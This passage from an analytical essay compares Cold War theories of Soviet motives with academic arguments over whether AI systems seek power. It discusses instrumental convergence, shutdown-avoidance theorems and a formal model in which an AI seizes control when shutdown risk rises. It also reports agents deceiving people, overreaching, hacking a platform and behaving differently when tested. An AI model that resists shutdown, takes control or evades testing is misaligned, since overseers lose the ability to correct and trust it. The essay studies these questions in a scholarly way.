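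The view that the Soviet Union was simply a status quo power is also hard to defend. Its leaders organised separatists in Iran and approved an invasion of South Korea when they thought they could get away with it. Leffler himself accepts that Stalin exploited weakness, and that probably no American policy could have calmed Soviet suspicions in the early Cold War. His account is most convincing on Poland and on the fear of a hostile Afghanistan, and least convincing on Korea.

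Gaddis's emphasis on Stalin's character can still help explain how far Soviet control went in Eastern Europe, but not the invasion of Afghanistan 26 years after Stalin's death. Zubok and Pleshakov's mixture of revolution and empire fits more of the cases, partly because it allows for more motives. Some ideology also appears in the private records. Andropov used Lenin's teaching about revolutionary situations to argue against sending troops in March 1979, and in December he promised that intervention would restore Leninist principles in Kabul. Since he used the same doctrine to support both positions, it probably didn't determine which one he took.

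Radchenko objects to separating security from ideology. He argues that a buffer of client states might have protected a communist regime, or communism might have been a way to control the buffer. His own explanation has a similar problem. He writes that Soviet leaders wanted the United States to recognize them as either a principal partner or a principal adversary, so both cooperation and confrontation could count as evidence for it. The political scientist Kathryn Stoner, who also contributed to the discussion of his book, thinks he neglects domestic politics, economics and structural forces. The desire for recognition explains Brezhnev's interest in the Helsinki Accords better than fear does, but it was also one of the main reasons the Politburo decided not to send troops to Afghanistan in March 1979.

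## Artificial agents: power as a means or as a final goal

Philosophers and computer scientists have a dispute about artificial intelligence that resembles the one about states. Some expect any sufficiently capable AI system to seek resources and influence, because these help with almost any goal. Others think only systems with certain goals would do so. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that several arguments for expecting AI systems to seek power resemble neorealist ones.

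Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to want some of the same things. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a convergent instrumental goal as one that makes an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across many different final goals and circumstances. For example, a system that makes paperclips and one that looks for new medicines could both use more computing power, and neither can finish its work if someone switches it off.

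An agent that wants power only as a means is not necessarily a security seeker. Instrumental convergence covers both an agent that resists being switched off, to protect what it has, and one that takes over factories to make more paperclips. The second is closer to a government that conquers a province for its iron, which Glaser would call greedy.

### A theorem about most goals

The early arguments for instrumental convergence were informal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published in 2021) develops a formal theory of which actions tend to be best across many different goals. In the paper's model, an agent moves between a finite number of situations, and a reward function assigns each situation a value. The paper defines an agent's power in a situation as, roughly, the average value it could achieve from there across many possible reward functions.

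Suppose each situation's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and a patient agent can settle in one situation for good. An agent that has been shut down has only one situation available, worth 1/2 on average. An agent that is still on and can choose among nine other situations gets the best of nine random numbers, which averages 9/10. If power is the average reward an agent can get, staying on gives it more power.

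The theorem concerns how many goals would make an agent avoid shutdown. If the ten situations all have different rewards, and we rearrange those rewards in every possible way, shutdown gets the highest reward in one tenth of the arrangements, and the agent does best by staying on in the rest. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that options leading to a larger set of possible futures are optimal for most arrangements of the rewards.

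The theorem applies to agents that always choose the best course of action in a finite model, so it does not show that trained AI systems will seek power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems rarely choose the best course of action in complex environments. They also point out that designers try to choose good rewards, so the arrangements are not all equally likely in practice. They conjecture but do not prove that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense.

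Later work moved somewhat closer to trained systems. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued that a system that learns some goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation (as described in Clark, *The Veto Variable*, 2026). Their result was also theoretical, and it assumed that the system learns such a goal.

### When power cannot be ranked

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney asks whether instrumental convergence holds without such specific assumptions about rewards. Tarsney considers an agent with randomly generated goals that always chooses the option with the best expected outcome, and counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

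A random agent is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. If the first option improves the agent's abilities in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. But most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that no ranking of all options by power can reliably predict which ones a random agent is more likely to choose.

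Tarsney's proof uses a choice between two kinds of power. There are four possible outcomes, and the agent can either rule one out and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to a half and leave the others at a sixth each. An "easy to please" agent values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, while a "hard to please" agent values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0.

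| Option | Value if easy to please | Value if hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Make one outcome more likely | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome, so predicting their choices requires knowing something about their goals.

The prediction that agents will seek power is stronger for an agent that could gain almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Such power would be useful for almost any goal, so most agents would be tempted by it unless their prospects were already very good or they would have to give up a great deal to seek it. Mearsheimer makes a similar claim about states close to dominating their region. If AI systems instead have to coexist with many strong rivals, Tarsney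 thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what they will do.

### From useful to pursued

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument that AI threatens humanity requires a still stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad argues that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish this.

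One of those defences is that training may give AI systems goals their designers did not intend. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, and it learned to value the keys themselves. Thorstad replies that such examples often involve very simple systems, whereas language models understand a good deal about morality. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave sensible reasons.

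The refusal is weak evidence of the model's goals, since a system with dangerous goals might give the same answer to avoid suspicion. A system can also understand a rule and still break it, and Rendall and colleagues cite cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules to obtain rewards. But breaking rules to finish a task is far from seeking lasting control. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that agents routinely deceived people or overreached when tasks were hard. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

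Thorstad also questions the practice of counting goals. Suppose designers replaced the shutdown situation in the earlier example with 91 harmless ones, in which the agent counts sheep forever. One of those 91 would then have the highest reward in 91 per cent of the arrangements, so by the same reasoning most agents would choose to count sheep. If a sophisticated agent would see that these situations are much alike, the number of situations is a poor guide to what it will choose. Counting possible goals also does not establish which ones training is likely to produce. For example, most rearrangements of a kind person's values would make that person cruel, but this does not mean the person came close to being cruel.

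Thorstad's objections weaken the prediction of catastrophe more than they weaken Tarsney's limited thesis. Tarsney leaves open how likely training is to produce dangerous goals, but adds that even a 50 per cent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be reason enough to worry. The argument about states is similarly limited, because it shows that fear can cause expansion without showing that it usually does.

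### Fear of interference and desire for more

A simple model by Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, shows how fear of shutdown could lead an AI system to seize control. The system earns a reward of 1 in each period, but people may shut it down in any period with probability *p*. It can take control at a one-time cost *C*, after which nobody can shut it down. If *d* is the weight it gives to the next period relative to this one, remaining under human control is worth

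1 / (1 − *d*(1 − *p*)),

while taking control is worth

*d* / (1 − *d*) − *C*.

Suppose *d* is 0.99 and *C* is 20, so taking control is worth 79. If the chance of shutdown is 0.1 per cent per period, staying under control is worth about 91 and the system cooperates. If people become nervous and the chance rises to 1 per cent, staying under control is worth about 50 and the system takes control. Human precautions can therefore provoke the behaviour they were meant to prevent, as arms can in the spiral model. A less patient system, with *d* at 0.9, would not take control at either level of risk, even if *C* were 0.

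The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes the system more aggressive. If a takeover failed half the time and failure led to shutdown, it would be worth 49.5 even if *C* were zero, slightly less than remaining under control at the higher risk.

The guaranteed-safety test also separates fear from desire in artificial agents. If people could guarantee never to shut the system down, cooperation would be worth 100 to it and taking control at most 99, so the system would have no reason to rebel. But if control also let the system double its reward in each later period, taking control would be worth 178 after subtracting what the system loses by doing so, and the guarantee would not be enough to prevent rebellion. The system would be greedy in Glaser's terms, even if it wanted the extra resources only to make more paperclips.

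Rendall and colleagues note that people and AI systems might each have reason to strike first even though both would prefer to cooperate. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining model to such a conflict and argues that rapid growth in AI capabilities would make it hard for either side to trust a deal. Goldstein therefore suggests capping increases in AI capabilities, much as Fearon's rising state could give up some sources of its new strength. But Goldstein assumes that AI systems' goals can conflict with people's, so the argument does not show that conflict would arise without such goals.

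An AI system with reason to prevent interference might not need to fight humans to do so. Clark argues that a system devoted to human welfare would have no reason to destroy humanity, but might still gain by influencing the few people who can override it. A system unsure of its goals or competence can instead have reason to accept human correction, because it could benefit, whereas governments seldom see foreign interference as helpful.

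### Goals that can be satisfied

An AI system with a modest goal might still seek more power. If it had to deliver 100 machine parts, extra resources might keep raising its chance of success without ever making success certain. Extra power has a similar effect for the state in the stopping-point model. The AI system would stop once the drawbacks of the next addition outweighed its benefits.

Whether the system seeks power also depends on how well it expects to do without a takeover. If it already has a 99 per cent chance of achieving its goal, even absolute power would add only one percentage point, so it should refuse any gamble for power that has more than a 1 per cent chance of ruining the goal. If its chance of success is only 10 per cent, it might accept much worse odds. A system that wants as many paperclips as possible may never be so close to achieving its goal, because there could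 always be more paperclips to make.

Some agents might also dislike power itself. Tarsney accepts that a strong enough aversion to power could outweigh any practical advantage of having it, so an observer who knew nothing about an agent's preferences could not be certain that it would seek power. Mearsheimer's example of the Caribbean islands that the United States did not annex suggests that the same is true of states.

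### Judging an AI system's motives

A system that secretly copies itself to another computer might be trying to avoid deletion or to gain computing power. Training rewards behaviour, and Rendall and colleagues point out that many different goals could produce the same behaviour. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), had to infer the agents' motives from their conduct and written reasoning.

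Unlike historians, AI researchers can place copies of the same system in slightly different situations. They could offer every copy more resources but threaten only some with shutdown. If the unthreatened copies also took the resources, self-protection could not be the whole explanation. However, leading systems can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently during them.

### Where the comparison with states breaks down

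Defensive and offensive realism both assume that states want to survive, but researchers have to show why an AI system would. Tarsney argues that survival rarely reduces an agent's options, because an agent that no longer exists has no choices, while a surviving agent could usually do nothing, with much the same result as if it didn't exist. According to Clark, however, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found that an agent with random desires would be somewhat biased toward keeping those desires and leaving its options open, but not toward staying alive.

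Training also lets people influence an AI system's goals in a way that no state can influence a rival's. But developers cannot simply write those goals in, because a system learns them indirectly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that even discussion of AI in a model's training data can make the model more or less aligned with what people want. One of its test questions offers the model a legal loophole that would make it very hard for humans to modify or discontinue it.

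Competition might influence which goals developers give AI systems. Rendall and colleagues expect states to demand AI that serves their own interests, and think systems that do not prioritise accumulating power are likely to lose influence to those that do. This extends Rendall's earlier argument that competition favours states with expansionist beliefs. An AI system might then seek power because of its goals, but rivalry between states would help explain why it had them.
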